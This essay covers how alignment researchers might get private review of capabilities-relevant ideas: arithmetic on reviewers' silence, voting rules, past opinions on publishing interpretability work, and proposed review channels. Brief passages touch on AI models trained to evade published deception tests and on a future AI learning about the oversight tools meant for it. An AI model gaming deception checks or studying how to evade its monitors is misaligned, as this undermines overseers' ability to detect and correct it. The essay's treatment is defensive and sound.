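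Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, asked himself how long he should wait before publishing in an example from outside AI where nobody could fix the underlying danger. His answer was "Infinity", and he seems to be right about such cases. A 90-day wait gives a software company time to fix a flaw, so publishing it afterwards does less harm. A better training method has no flaw to fix, so waiting 90 days won't by itself make it safer to release. An author still benefits from a deadline, but it should be the date for deciding what to do next, with no presumption in favour of posting.

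MadHatter also argued that a secret is stable only when zero people, one person or everyone knows it, so telling a reviewer starts a process that ends with everyone knowing. If so, private review would be rather pointless. MadHatter acknowledged a difference between "permanently stable" and "stable for a long time", but guessed that it mattered more to other people. Most reviews need secrecy for only a few weeks, because the author will either post the idea or learn that it was already known. The objection is stronger when the reviewer says the idea should never be made public.

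### When silence counts as consent

People fail to reply for reasons unrelated to whether an idea is safe. *Commentless downvoting is not a good way to fight infohazards* complains that requests for advice get downvotes and no useful feedback. One reader recalled skimming such a request and deciding they didn't have much to say. An author who heard nothing from that reader might have concluded that the idea was safe.

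A calculation with invented numbers shows how little silence usually tells an author. Suppose the author thinks there is a 10% chance that the idea is dangerous. A reviewer who reads a dangerous idea notices the danger 80% of the time and always says so. A reviewer who sees nothing wrong, rightly or wrongly, replies only half the time, and nobody objects to a harmless idea. If there is a 50% chance that the reviewer never reads the page, the chance of silence is

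0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.55

for a dangerous idea, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for a harmless one. After hearing nothing, the author should put the chance of danger at

(0.1 × 0.55) / (0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.75) ≈ 0.075,

or 7.5%. The table compares this with other cases. In the fourth row, the author and reviewer have agreed that no reply by the deadline means no objection, and the reviewer is 95% likely to read the page.

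| What the author knows | Chance that the idea is dangerous |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| A stranger with a 10% chance of reading it hasn't replied | 9.6% |
| A reviewer with a 50% chance of reading it hasn't replied | 7.5% |
| A reviewer who agreed to object by a deadline hasn't objected | 2.6% |
| A reviewer has explicitly approved it | 2.2% |

Silence after an agreement is nearly as informative as approval, mainly because the reviewer has almost certainly read the page. If there were only a 50% chance that the reviewer had read it, the 2.6% would rise to 6.3%, even with the same agreement. So an author who wants to treat silence as consent should first ask the reviewer to confirm that they have read the idea, which takes a few seconds.

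This arrangement suits an idea the author would probably have posted anyway. For the trick porby's researcher found, the author should wait for an explicit yes, because when the deadline passes, a reviewer who has read the page may still be working out whether the gain would hold in a larger model.

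## What reviewers recommended, and how to act on it

An author who receives a reviewer's recommendation has almost nothing to compare it with. Nobody seems to have published a case in which a reviewer read an unpublished capabilities insight, recommended posting or withholding it, and gave reasons. Researchers have published judgements on particular work that was already public, and opinions about whole classes of work. These can help an author interpret a recommendation, but they don't show how often reviewers advise against posting.

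### Judgements on particular work

The best-documented case concerns induction heads, parts of a language model that detect when a sequence has appeared earlier in a text and predict that it will continue as it did before. Researchers at Anthropic described them in 2022. That December, other researchers proposed H3, an architecture for handling longer texts, and said the induction heads research had inspired part of their analysis. Most language models relate the words of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention, whose computation grows with n² for a text of length n. With H3, it grows with n log n. When a text goes from 1,000 words to 10,000, n² rises 100-fold and n log n rises about 13-fold.

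In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a LessWrong user presented H3 as a real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical, but guessed that H3 and its successor, Hyena, would probably not shorten AI timelines much. In a comment on the post, Lawrence Chan said that researchers had credited interpretability with capability advances before, and that as far as he knew, none of these had contributed to the leading models. He didn't find this very reassuring, because few capability advances of any kind last, so each case is weak evidence, and a single lasting one could matter a great deal.

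Another participant in these debates, James Payor, thought the Anthropic research on transformer circuits was great and was glad to have read it, but he expected that publishing it had been pretty harmful. He gave Hyena as an example of what it had inspired. Payor counted the inspiration itself as a harm, while Chan asked whether anything the research inspired had lasted. An author should ask which of these standards a reviewer's verdict is based on.

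Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, studied grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training examples. When someone suggested that his analysis might improve capabilities in the long run, Nanda replied that this was the kind of interpretability work that worried him least, because it dealt with toy models far from the frontier. He is probably right, but he was hardly neutral about his own work, and it was already public by then.

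### Five opinions from 2023

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) published five other people's opinions alongside their own advice. None of the five was reviewing a particular draft.

Richard, who chose to appear by first name only, thought publishing almost all of this research was straightforwardly good. He suspected that people who objected were following a moral rule against contributing to harm rather than estimating consequences. Even under that rule, he thought there were much bigger priorities, such as the effective altruism movement's relationship with AI companies.

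Nanda also wanted to publish and make the work easy to build on. He hoped for a large field with many academics, which meant accepting some people excited about capabilities. Before publishing, he would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without helping anyone understand networks. He wouldn't try to count indirect effects, such as someone later building on a fundamental insight, because he thought this was too hard and too paralysing. Like Hobbhahn and Chan, he thought newcomers worried far too much about their first projects.

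Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, doubted that the question should single out mechanistic interpretability, since other basic research carries the same risk. He said many methods make a network easier to understand but worse at its task, and thought publishing those methods might be especially important. If work is too risky to publish, he said, it may often be better not to do it. He wanted people who do take on risky work to have no financial stake in the result.

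Lucius, evidently the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq, was more worried about the research succeeding. He thought proper alignment would probably require understanding language models well enough to write one roughly as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training. Anyone who understood that much could probably also build much stronger models. He wanted researchers to set up firmer secrecy norms and nondisclosure agreements based on honour instead of law before this happened. He feared that if they waited, they would lose time setting these up when they had the least time left.

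Nate Soares said that if he had magic powers of coordination, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared research freely with each other but not with outsiders, and promised not to use it to advance capabilities. In a post of his own, he was more cautious about what to do without such powers. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that a successful field would find serious capability improvements before it solved alignment, and would need privacy by then.

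Two of the five, Richard and Nanda, clearly favoured publishing nearly everything. Bushnaq and Soares wanted at least the most powerful results shared only within closed circles, and Casper gave no overall answer. None told authors to immediately stop publishing ordinary interpretability work. Hobbhahn and Chan chose whom to ask from among people in alignment, so the five weren't a random sample, and their answers don't show how common each view was among researchers.

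The comments leaned further towards publishing. Roughly six commenters favoured it and three wanted more caution, but people who comment are not a random sample either. One commenter at the University of Melbourne said his colleagues would keep publishing papers whatever LessWrong decided, and he thought it would be progress if they switched to interpretability. Another quoted someone who argued that interpretability improves through thousands of people using and fixing its tools, as cars did. That person would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if everyone could then look inside their models.

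Payor took a cautious view and preferred invitation-only workshops and sharing within a research group. When somebody asked for examples of people trying to keep work within a local cluster, he had none.

Much of this disagreement is about whether understanding a network helps alignment and capabilities equally. Bushnaq expected the two benefits to grow together, and Hobbhahn and Chan thought this likely. Casper's examples suggest that a result can help one much more than the other. If Bushnaq is right, the lack of harm so far mostly shows that interpretability doesn't work very well yet, and a reviewer's approval of one result this year is little evidence that the next will be safe. Hobbhahn and Chan also warned that a few decisions will have most of the impact, so an author who has safely published five minor findings shouldn't conclude that a major one will be safe too.

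### What has changed since

Several of the five have continued to publish, but it isn't clear whether any of them has changed their mind about publishing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, including Casper, Bushnaq and Nanda, 2025) publicly sets out the field's unsolved problems. Goodfire, an interpretability company, also lists a June 2025 paper by Bushnaq and others on its research page. Bushnaq's publishing doesn't contradict his earlier view, since he was worried about a breakthrough.

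Nanda has changed his mind about what interpretability can achieve. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he said that he didn't think people should expect interpretability, or any other safety method, to find deceptive AI with complete reliability. That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described how his team at Google DeepMind had turned from complete reverse-engineering to methods it could test on current models. He was discussing research aims, not publication. But methods that work on current models may be useful to developers sooner, so the question he recommended asking before publishing may now matter more often.

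The evidence about past harm has also become less clear. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits sustained study of attention with many fundamental improvements to models. Much of that study was informal and intuitive, so people who count only highly structured analysis as interpretability may leave it out. Hobbhahn and Chan's observation that interpretability had led to very few capability gains therefore depends partly on how the term is defined.

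Opinions about other classes of work differ even more. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that publishing what existing systems can and can't do significantly reduces risk, even if it attracts investment. It also supports publishing small improvements in how people build agents when these are hard to separate from the test results. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* recommends publishing no capabilities research, not even announcements that something is possible with the method left out. A reviewer who agrees with the first might approve a careful measurement of a released model, and one who agrees with the second would reject a graph showing the gain from a secret training trick. An author could reasonably accept both decisions.

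### A ladder of answers

Reviewers have more choices than yes and no. The main ones can be arranged as a ladder, starting with the most open:

| Answer | Who learns of the idea | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Anyone | The idea is harmless, or helps alignment much more than capabilities |
| Post without a demonstration or publicity | Mostly people already looking for it | Any use in capabilities is distant or doubtful |
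| Circulate among a few people | Named readers who have agreed to keep it private | A safety team needs it, but a developer could use it too |
| Wait until others publish | Only the reviewers for now | Somebody else will probably publish it soon |
| File it away | Only the reviewers | The gain is direct and the safety benefit small |
| Stop the work | Only the reviewers | The next result would be more dangerous than this one |

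In their proposal for differential publishing, Hobbhahn and Chan distinguish four audiences, in increasing order of effort and readership: a small circle that shares private documents, then three public venues, which are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a preprint server, and a major conference. They thought that, of the public venues, the forums probably had the highest share of readers who care about alignment. Academics rarely count a blog post as research, so someone who needs their recognition has to release at least a preprint. Publishing is also the most obvious way for an unknown researcher to get noticed by an employer, which a reviewer with a secure job can easily forget when advising against it.

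Posting quietly usually means writing for a forum, leaving out the impressive graph and not advertising the post. Such a post can still spread. Hobbhahn and Chan recalled that Nanda's grokking work spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral. Fame can also get an idea noticed, and one commenter added unusually compelling explanations, control of research funding and code that works immediately.

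The type of result can help a reviewer decide how widely it should circulate. Hobbhahn and Chan saw very little risk in sharing another example of a known finding, and not much in sharing work on probing, which tries to detect what a network represents internally. They were most cautious about foundational insights that could change how people design or train networks. They also gave a reason for narrow circulation unrelated to stronger models. If researchers publish every test for deception, developers may train their systems to pass those tests while other kinds of deception remain. Researchers can avoid this by keeping some tests private.

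The same commenter suggested holding back an idea that somebody else is likely to publish before very advanced AI arrives, even if it has some value for alignment, and working on something else in the meantime. If the idea turns out to be wrong, the author has lost very little. This advice works less well for an author whose other projects all depend on the idea.

Another commenter thought people should do whatever research teaches them most. If it unexpectedly produces an important capabilities result, they can "put it into your filing cabinet and walk away". A third commenter had constantly thought of ways to improve networks and tried them, but usually found that they failed or already existed. Casper and Nanda preferred to avoid such projects from the start. *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work* partly supports both positions. It argues that unpublished work still brings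 advanced AI closer as information leaks, but potentially by much less than published work.

There is one public description of an idea in the filing cabinet, although its author mentioned no reviewer. A LessWrong user who worked with language models thought that a single breakthrough might close half the remaining distance to AGI, and had a concrete plan for finding it. The user thought the idea would be worth about $20,000 of rented computing if bringing AGI closer were a good thing. The user didn't think it was, so they filed the idea under "Well, maybe" and stored some specific predictions somewhere safe.

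A critic complained that readers could refute the idea if they knew what it was, and that several leading companies were working on it anyway. The user answered that timing matters even if somebody will eventually find the idea, just as a cancer patient would choose to live twelve months instead of six. The critic also asked for a date by which the user would admit to being wrong. This was reasonable, and the user could have given one without revealing the method.

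Stopping the work is partly a separate decision, because an author can post a harmless early result and then choose not to pursue it. Tamsin Leake, who thought nearly all ideas about AI were potentially dangerous, would start most of them on the third rung or below.

### Three reviewers and three answers

Suppose porby's fictional researcher sends the training trick to three reviewers. The first says "post" because she expects the gain to disappear in a larger model. The second says "share narrowly" because a safety team that studies unusual inputs could use the method. The third says "hold" because a competent team with AI agents could reproduce it within a week.

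No answer has a majority, but two reviewers oppose posting the trick now and two accept showing it to a few people, so majority rule leads to narrow sharing. With an odd number of reviewers, the middle answer beats any other in a head-to-head vote, as long as each reviewer prefers answers closer to their own. If any one reviewer can veto sharing, the researcher holds the trick back. If the researcher relies on personal judgement, any of the three answers is possible.

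To compare how often the rules go wrong, suppose each reviewer only says whether to post an idea and has the same made-up 20% chance of being wrong as before, independently of the other reviewers.

| Rule with three reviewers | Dangerous ideas posted | Harmless ideas withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Post if most approve | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Withhold if anyone objects | 0.8% | 48.8% |
| Post if anyone approves | 48.8% | 0.8% |

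An author who wants to post will tend to find the reviewer who said yes the most convincing, which has the same effect as the last rule, though few authors would adopt that rule deliberately. A nervous author can likewise turn one person's doubts into a veto. Personal judgement is safest if the author writes down, before reading any answers, what would be a good enough reason to post or withhold.

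A veto prevents nearly all mistaken releases but withholds almost half of the harmless ideas. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous ideas are. Suppose that 100 ideas in 1,000 are dangerous. Compared with majority rule, a veto stops about 10 more dangerous ideas and withholds about 346 more harmless ones, or 36 for each danger it stops. It is the better rule only if a mistaken release is more than 36 times as bad as a mistaken hold. (Conjecture's requirement of a strong majority falls somewhere between the two.)

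For porby's trick, 10% is too low a starting point, since the trick has already made a model stronger. If the researcher starts at 50%, a veto withholds only four more harmless ideas for each extra danger it stops. By the same arithmetic, two objections and one approval raise the chance that the trick is dangerous from 50% to 80%:

(0.5 × 0.384) / (0.5 × 0.384 + 0.5 × 0.096) = 0.8,

where 0.384 and 0.096 are the chances of exactly two objections to a dangerous idea and to a harmless one.

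Counting votes leaves out the reviewers' reasons, which may matter more than the votes. If the first reviewer has watched this method fail in a model a hundred times larger, her evidence could outweigh both objections. If she only means that most tricks fail at scale, the other two probably know that already. The researcher should collect the three answers separately, so that reviewers don't copy each other, and then send each reviewer the others' reasons without their names, since one of them may well change their answer.

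The researcher should also ask what evidence supports the "hold". A former Conjecture researcher proposed that nobody should call an idea an infohazard without strong evidence that it advances capabilities by more than a typical paper at a leading conference, works at scale, isn't already known in the field, and has no safety use. porby's trick fails this test because it also improves alignment benchmarks and nobody has tried it on a large model, so the test seems too strict for deciding whether to wait. One critic objected to requiring proof at scale, since part of a new kind of AI may do nothing impressive until someone has built the other parts. The test is more useful as a list of things to find out before withholding an idea for years.

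A sensible decision is to keep the trick from the public and offer it to one safety team, after giving the third reviewer a chance to object to that team. The team could test it privately on a model ten times larger. If the gain disappears, the researcher can post the method with the failed test. If the gain remains, the method stays private, and the researcher can ask whether the findings about unusual inputs would be safe to post separately. Starting with the more cautious answer only delays posting, provided somebody returns to the question.

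### When to look again

A decision to withhold an idea should include a date for reconsidering it. Wentworth expected most secrecy to be temporary, since most ideas won't affect capabilities dramatically. Without a date, an author can easily keep withholding an idea long after the original worry has gone.

Setting a date to reconsider also greatly reduces the loss from withholding a harmless idea. Suppose a permanent hold loses five years of use. A three-month hold loses a twentieth as much. With one dangerous idea in ten, a veto was worthwhile only if a mistaken release was more than 36 times as bad as permanently withholding a harmless idea. With a three-month hold, that threshold falls to 1.8 times. This assumes that the second look gets the right answer, which is more likely if the author has learned something in the meantime.

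The date can therefore depend on when a test could settle the question. porby's researcher might allow three months for the safety team's experiment, while an idea whose danger depends on some future type of AI might need only a yearly check. The idea should be looked at sooner if, for example, another group publishes the method or a reviewer learns that it isn't new. Approvals can go out of date too. If a reviewer approves an interpretability tool because it barely works, and the author later makes it work well, the author should ask again before posting the new version.

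Withholding an idea can occasionally attract attention. During the Second World War, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov wrote to Stalin to argue for an atomic bomb project. One of his arguments was that scientists in the United States, Britain and Germany had suddenly stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A reader of Wentworth's post relayed this story as a warning about abrupt silence. Hardly anyone will notice when an unknown author doesn't post, but a researcher with a popular series on one training method should avoid announcing that the next part is too dangerous to publish. They can continue their harmless work and leave the idea out.

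porby's researcher could keep the decision beside the access list, without describing the method:

> I'm not posting the method for now. One safety team is testing it on a larger model. I'll reconsider on 15 January, or sooner if somebody publishes the method or the test fails. If the test confirms the gain, I'll keep the method private for another six months and ask one new reviewer.

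## Attempts to build a standing review channel

An author who wants a private review may have nobody to send the idea to. Staff at a company usually have someone to send it to. Anthropic, for example, has said that it judges each release case by case and has a formal infohazard review procedure for the difficult ones. Independent researchers mostly rely on informal networks. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby thought these networks worked to some degree but were hard to expand safely.

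Standing review channels are hard to enlarge because they depend on trust between pairs of people. Ten researchers make 45 pairs, so everyone can know everyone else reasonably well, but a hundred make 4,950. A group that large has to rely on introductions, and whoever introduces a stranger risks their reputation on someone they may have met only twice. Newcomers can't show that they handle confidential work well until somebody gives them some, and few people will do that for a stranger.

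Even an established writer can have trouble finding a private reviewer. Before she made her case for near-total privacy, Tamsin Leake wrote that she would trust Yudkowsky with any of her posts but couldn't keep sending him links. That left her with the very few people she both trusted with dangerous ideas and could message without awkwardness. porby's fictional researcher may not know anyone who meets both conditions.

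Between 2020 and 2023, people proposed several longer-lasting arrangements. The proposals differ mainly in who would review an idea and how many people could read it.

### A public list

The easiest proposal to carry out was a web page of tools and resources for thinking about AI infohazards, which a commenter suggested in reply to Kosoy's 2020 request for a shared publication policy. The page would include a list of trusted people with "an open offer to discuss and offer feedback in confidence", and could also link to guidelines without endorsing any of them. The commenter thought Kosoy's policy was worth having too, but considered it a much more ambitious, long-term project.

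A list of reviewers would need one person to keep it up to date, and each reviewer would see only what authors chose to send. Deciding whom to include is the difficult part. One reader of Leake's post was uneasy about the social effects of an explicit, community-wide list of "trusted people". Leaving someone off could look like an accusation, and the list would show anyone who wanted unpublished ideas whom to befriend. A list of people who are merely willing to read drafts would avoid some of this, but authors would have to judge for themselves whom to trust, which is hardest for newcomers.

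Two years later, porby wondered about a register, which was much the same idea, and thought one "might already exist somewhere". Either nobody had made the list, or it was so obscure that porby hadn't heard of it despite asking around about this sort of infrastructure. A list that obscure would help a newcomer about as little as no list at all.

### porby's hub

porby's own proposal, from September 2022, was an independent system for any alignment work that wasn't obviously safe to publish. Researchers from any organisation, or none, could submit anything from a question to a whole paper with its data and code. Submitting would be easy, but reading would require explicit approval, and only a handful of people could see the most sensitive material.

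Access permissions would have to vary from one submission to the next rather than follow a simple hierarchy, because an organisation might be willing to show a result to an independent researcher but not to a competitor's employee, however senior. Contracts would back up the technical protections, since large organisations would probably want a legal guarantee. Most authors couldn't search the private material themselves, so some people with access would have to monitor submissions and advise authors, for instance by telling them that another group was already working on the same problem.

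porby did not intend the hub to be a "repository of doom". It would hold alignment research that overlapped with capabilities a little too much for comfort, so ordinary good security would do. Anyone determined to get at such research would find it much easier to hire a senior person from a leading company than to kidnap somebody with access.

One reader wanted an encrypted, air-gapped or even paper library, because a future AI trained on the internet could read about the tools people planned to use against it. porby agreed that keeping such material out of easily scraped training data was worthwhile and took little effort. But porby didn't want to make the system much harder to use to guard against an AI that could break in but somehow wasn't already lethal without the research.

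The hub might also encourage people to do more alignment research that touches on capabilities. porby expected this to do little harm, because the people it encouraged would be the ones who had held back out of worry about publishing. porby also suspected that this worry was steering researchers away from important problems, such as preventing strange behaviour on unusual inputs. Some overlap between alignment and capabilities research is nearly unavoidable. For example, a proof about how much computation a type of network needs could help alignment but also indicate which designs are more capable.

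porby then contacted people in the field, about a dozen by a later count. Their general view was that the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't seem to solve a problem that any of them actually had. porby also came to expect that people in large organisations would submit only what they would have been willing to publish anyway. That would leave out the researcher porby had imagined whose employer refuses to release a finding.

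The worst result was that there were "zero enthusiastic takers" for coordinating between groups with different access, which the hub depended on. Without volunteers, somebody would have to pay highly trusted, well-informed people to coordinate instead of doing research, which porby found questionable. porby still believed there was an important hole in coordination but concluded that the proposal didn't fill it well, and wasn't sure what would.

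If one in ten suitable people would have volunteered enthusiastically, the chance that none of the twelve would is 0.9^12, or 28%. If one in four would have, the chance is only 3%. Volunteers were therefore probably uncommon, though a poll this small can't rule out a few. These figures also assume a random sample, and porby didn't choose the twelve at random. The twelve were considering whether to run a hub, which is a much larger job than reading one confidential page, and some people who would never agree to that might review a draft twice a year.

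### The hours involved

porby hoped the work would be manageable, since the field was tiny and only a small part of its research would need the hub. An illustration with invented numbers suggests how much work it might be. Suppose that 20 submissions arrive each month, each goes to three reviewers, and a review takes two hours. That comes to

20 × 3 × 2 = 120 hours a month,

or about three quarters of a full-time job, before anyone checks for conflicts of interest or chases late replies. If each reviewer can spare two hours a month, the hub needs 60 of them. That is a fifth of the field if there are about 300 alignment researchers, the figure used earlier to compare alignment with the rest of AI. Twelve reviewers would have to give ten hours a month each.

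A small shortage of reviewer time gradually creates a long delay. If reviewers can supply only 100 hours a month, they finish about 17 submissions and the queue grows by about three. After a year, 40 submissions are waiting, and a new one waits more than two months before anyone opens it.

Other arrangements need less time:

| Arrangement for 20 submissions | Hours a month |
|---|---|
| Three reviewers for each | 120 |
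| Two reviewers for each, and a third if they disagree (32% of the time) | 93 |
| One reviewer for each | 40 |
| A 15-minute first look at each, then three reviewers for one in four | 35 |

The last arrangement gives the most worrying ideas the most attention and takes the least reviewer time. But a tired first reviewer with 15 minutes may approve an idea that three careful reviewers would have flagged. The first reviewer also sees all 20 ideas, and so has to be exceptionally trustworthy.

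Software could handle the submissions but would save little of this time, because somebody would still have to read them. One reader suggested building the hub on GlobaLeaks, an open-source system for receiving confidential reports, and porby thought it might be worth a look.

### Leventov's shared workspace

Roman Leventov, who also wrote about the problem in January 2023, thought porby had given up too easily. He argued that it was wrong to judge the hub by whether it would solve each researcher's own problems, because its purpose was to solve a collective coordination problem.

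Suppose one of 300 researchers spends 100 hours a year coordinating a channel that saves each of them one hour. The group saves 300 hours, three times what the coordinator spends. But each researcher saves only one hour, so a poll would find mild interest, and the coordinator loses 99 hours, so nobody would volunteer. This is much like what porby found, but porby would have found the same if the hub were a bad idea, so the poll doesn't show which explanation is right.

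porby accepted the point in principle ("True!") but replied that this particular system would still need a lot of organisers' time and enough users to be worth visiting. The few people who could organise it were typically busy with other things, so porby expected that it would end up unused. A collective benefit is a good reason for a funder to pay a coordinator, but someone still has to be willing to take the job.

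Leventov proposed removing most of the coordination. An AI safety lab, or preferably a group of them, would open a single private space, much like a company's internal documents and chat. Outside researchers could join by signing a nondisclosure agreement, accepting limits on what they published and promising not to compete. They would get no salary and report to nobody. The labs would in effect have a larger research group, though they couldn't direct it, and would need to provide only some legal and computing support.

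He saw two problems himself. Academics, including doctoral students, want to publish, so the scheme might attract only independent researchers. There are far fewer of them, and he worried that some wouldn't be able to contribute much. Each new member would also increase the risk of a leak, perhaps by enough to cancel out the value of their work. He thought both problems would be smaller if several labs took part, and that the labs could then also agree on common rules for handling sensitive research.

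Everyone in the space could read everything, so nobody would have to decide who saw what. That would save work but give up the main protection porby had wanted. Conjecture had expected anything it told all its staff to get out, and a shared space has the same weakness. The risk may be acceptable for the "mildly" infohazardous discussions Leventov had in mind, such as comparing approaches to building AGI, but the space would be a poor place to share porby's training trick. Nobody would be responsible for replying, either, so a newcomer could wait as long for an answer there as on a public forum.

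Leventov couldn't imagine that nobody would use the space. At least three people had written LessWrong posts about their frustration with the problem, readers had agreed with them, and another safety researcher had told him privately that he shared the frustration. This is decent evidence that the problem was real, but porby's contacts had also been sympathetic. Leventov described the lab that would lead the project only in general terms and didn't name one that had agreed to lead it.

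### Private groups on LessWrong

Leake wanted a platform, perhaps LessWrong, that would let her choose which people or groups could read each post. She pointed out that a single "trusted" label wouldn't work, because an author might want senior researchers to read a post without having earned access to everything those researchers could read. She suggested grouping readers by organisation, or using permission to post on the Alignment Forum as a rough sign of who could be trusted.

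One reader preferred a feature that would let anyone start a research group whose members could post privately to each other. Another reader thought organisations might also use such groups to keep their own projects separate. LessWrong would supply the software, and each group would decide whom to admit.

This would spare established groups some trouble with links and permissions. It would help newcomers less, because an author without contacts can start a group but has nobody to add to it. To act as a review channel, a group would have to accept submissions from outsiders and appoint somebody to answer them, which raises the staffing problem again.

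Most of the objections concerned security. One commenter argued that if people were serious about infohazards, they should ask how to keep them from the intelligence services of rival superpowers. He thought very few sites could do that, so in practice the researchers would be sharing their secrets only with the most capable and dangerous organisations. Another advised anyone with secrets that sensitive to write on paper and talk in places without microphones, but doubted that LessWrong users had any. Someone who appeared to speak for the site agreed that it couldn't withstand even a determined individual.

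This is a good reason not to store working code there, but a weaker reason to avoid private groups for ordinary drafts because, as Wentworth had pointed out, spies are unlikely to publish what they read. LessWrong's shared drafts already provide some of this private review, though the site's April 2026 warning about hacking would also apply to a private group.

### Soares's network

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares was almost entirely enthusiastic about a closed research community across organisations, whose members would share their findings with each other and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. He thought it much more important, though, to stop people from openly publishing direct capabilities research.

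Every member would be a potential reviewer and would get access to the others' unpublished work, which gives people a reason to take part that porby's hub lacked. But the promise is hard to check. Someone who learns why a neural network trains badly may use that knowledge without quite noticing, particularly if their employer builds such networks. A group that admits only people its members already know is safer, but it excludes the same newcomers as before.

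One commenter suggested that researchers stop publishing once their work seemed to be making real progress, and then collaborate only with people under nondisclosure agreements, which could be legally binding or based on honour. The field would keep central lists of trusted people and organisations, agree on standard security levels for communication, and perhaps set up a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that these measures would slow research down and hoped somebody would make it their job to start testing them immediately, but nobody in the discussion offered to.

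Other commenters doubted that members could keep their promise and still succeed. One argued that the ability to steer a powerful AI system is itself a powerful capability, so a successful alignment group might end up ahead of the companies it was worried about. Another feared that if the most cautious researchers withdraw into private networks, those who keep sharing openly will tend to be people who think alignment will take care of itself, and they may end up building the fastest-developing systems. This second worry applies more to withdrawing from capabilities work than to having a draft reviewed, and a network could limit the effect by publishing whatever its members judged harmless.

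### A hotline for biosecurity

People working to prevent engineered pandemics have a similar problem, and one of them proposed an "infohazard hotline". A newcomer could text a trusted person at any time to ask whether something was an infohazard, or where it would be appropriate to discuss it. The writer also suggested a manual with clearer guidance and a secure, moderated forum.

The hotline is the most practical model for a first opinion because it offers only a quick answer to a short question. Often the answer would be "that's in every textbook" or "don't send me any more, but talk to this person". Answering 20 questions a month, at five minutes each, would take less than two hours. The hotline would work less well for a training trick whose danger depends on experiments that nobody has run.

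Biosecurity also had something closer to a recognised authority. When a user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked how to disclose a new catastrophic risk, one reply recommended talking to someone senior at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker used to handling such issues. A member of its biosecurity team publicly offered to help people who were unsure about a possible infohazard. Kosoy's commenter had wanted a list of contacts like this.

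The hotline's proposer complained that Open Philanthropy's staff were chronically short of time. Senior people also disagreed about what counted as an infohazard, so newcomers couldn't learn a consistent rule and tended to defer to whoever they had spoken to. The proposal didn't specify who would answer the hotline. If one person did, the advice would be consistent, but that person's mistakes would spread to every caller.

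### Safety institutes as intermediaries

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advised governments and foundations on how to support alignment without accidentally speeding up dangerous capabilities. For findings that could do both, it suggested considering whether to share them only with people working to reduce risks. It said national AI safety institutes might be well placed to help with this sharing. As government bodies, they could at least pay their reviewers.

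Under such a scheme, a researcher might give a finding to an institute, which would pass it to safety teams that could use it. Circulating a finding narrowly is different from reviewing it, but the institute would still have to do much of a review, because it would need to judge what the finding could do before choosing suitable recipients.

Guest and colleagues expected that restricted sharing would often be inappropriate, because it goes against scientific norms of openness and makes it harder for others to check a finding or build on it. They also doubted that accidental capabilities insights were a major effect of alignment work, since so many people are already trying to make AI more capable on purpose. If they were right, an institute might need to handle only a few findings a year.

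They named two organisations that had expressed some intention to facilitate this kind of sharing: the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's members have large safety teams, but they also train the models that a capabilities insight would improve, so it is an odd place to send porby's trick. A government institute has less commercial interest in the trick, but that won't much reassure an author who worries about governments. In either case, an intention to help organisations exchange findings is not a commitment to answer an unknown researcher's email.

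Staffing a review channel would be harder than funding it. The reviewers would have to be people who understand the latest training methods, can keep a secret, and wouldn't do more good as researchers. The 120 hours in the earlier illustration come to less than one full-time salary, which a national institute could easily afford.

### Whether a channel exists now

It isn't clear whether any review list, hub or hotline for independent alignment researchers was operating in 2025 or 2026, or whether a safety institute was passing on sensitive findings of this kind. The lack of public information is only weak evidence against a private network, since its members have good reason not to advertise it. But a channel meant for strangers has to be easy for them to find.

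In May 2026, Tan guessed that AI companies were holding alignment research they could never publish, and called this "a huge gap that needs to be addressed". He was concerned with getting research out of companies rather than getting newcomers' drafts to reviewers, but a trusted intermediary could help with both.

An author who needs a reviewer today should ask whether a review channel has opened. Reasonable places to start would be a safety institute's public contact address and the grant-makers and training programmes that porby recommended.
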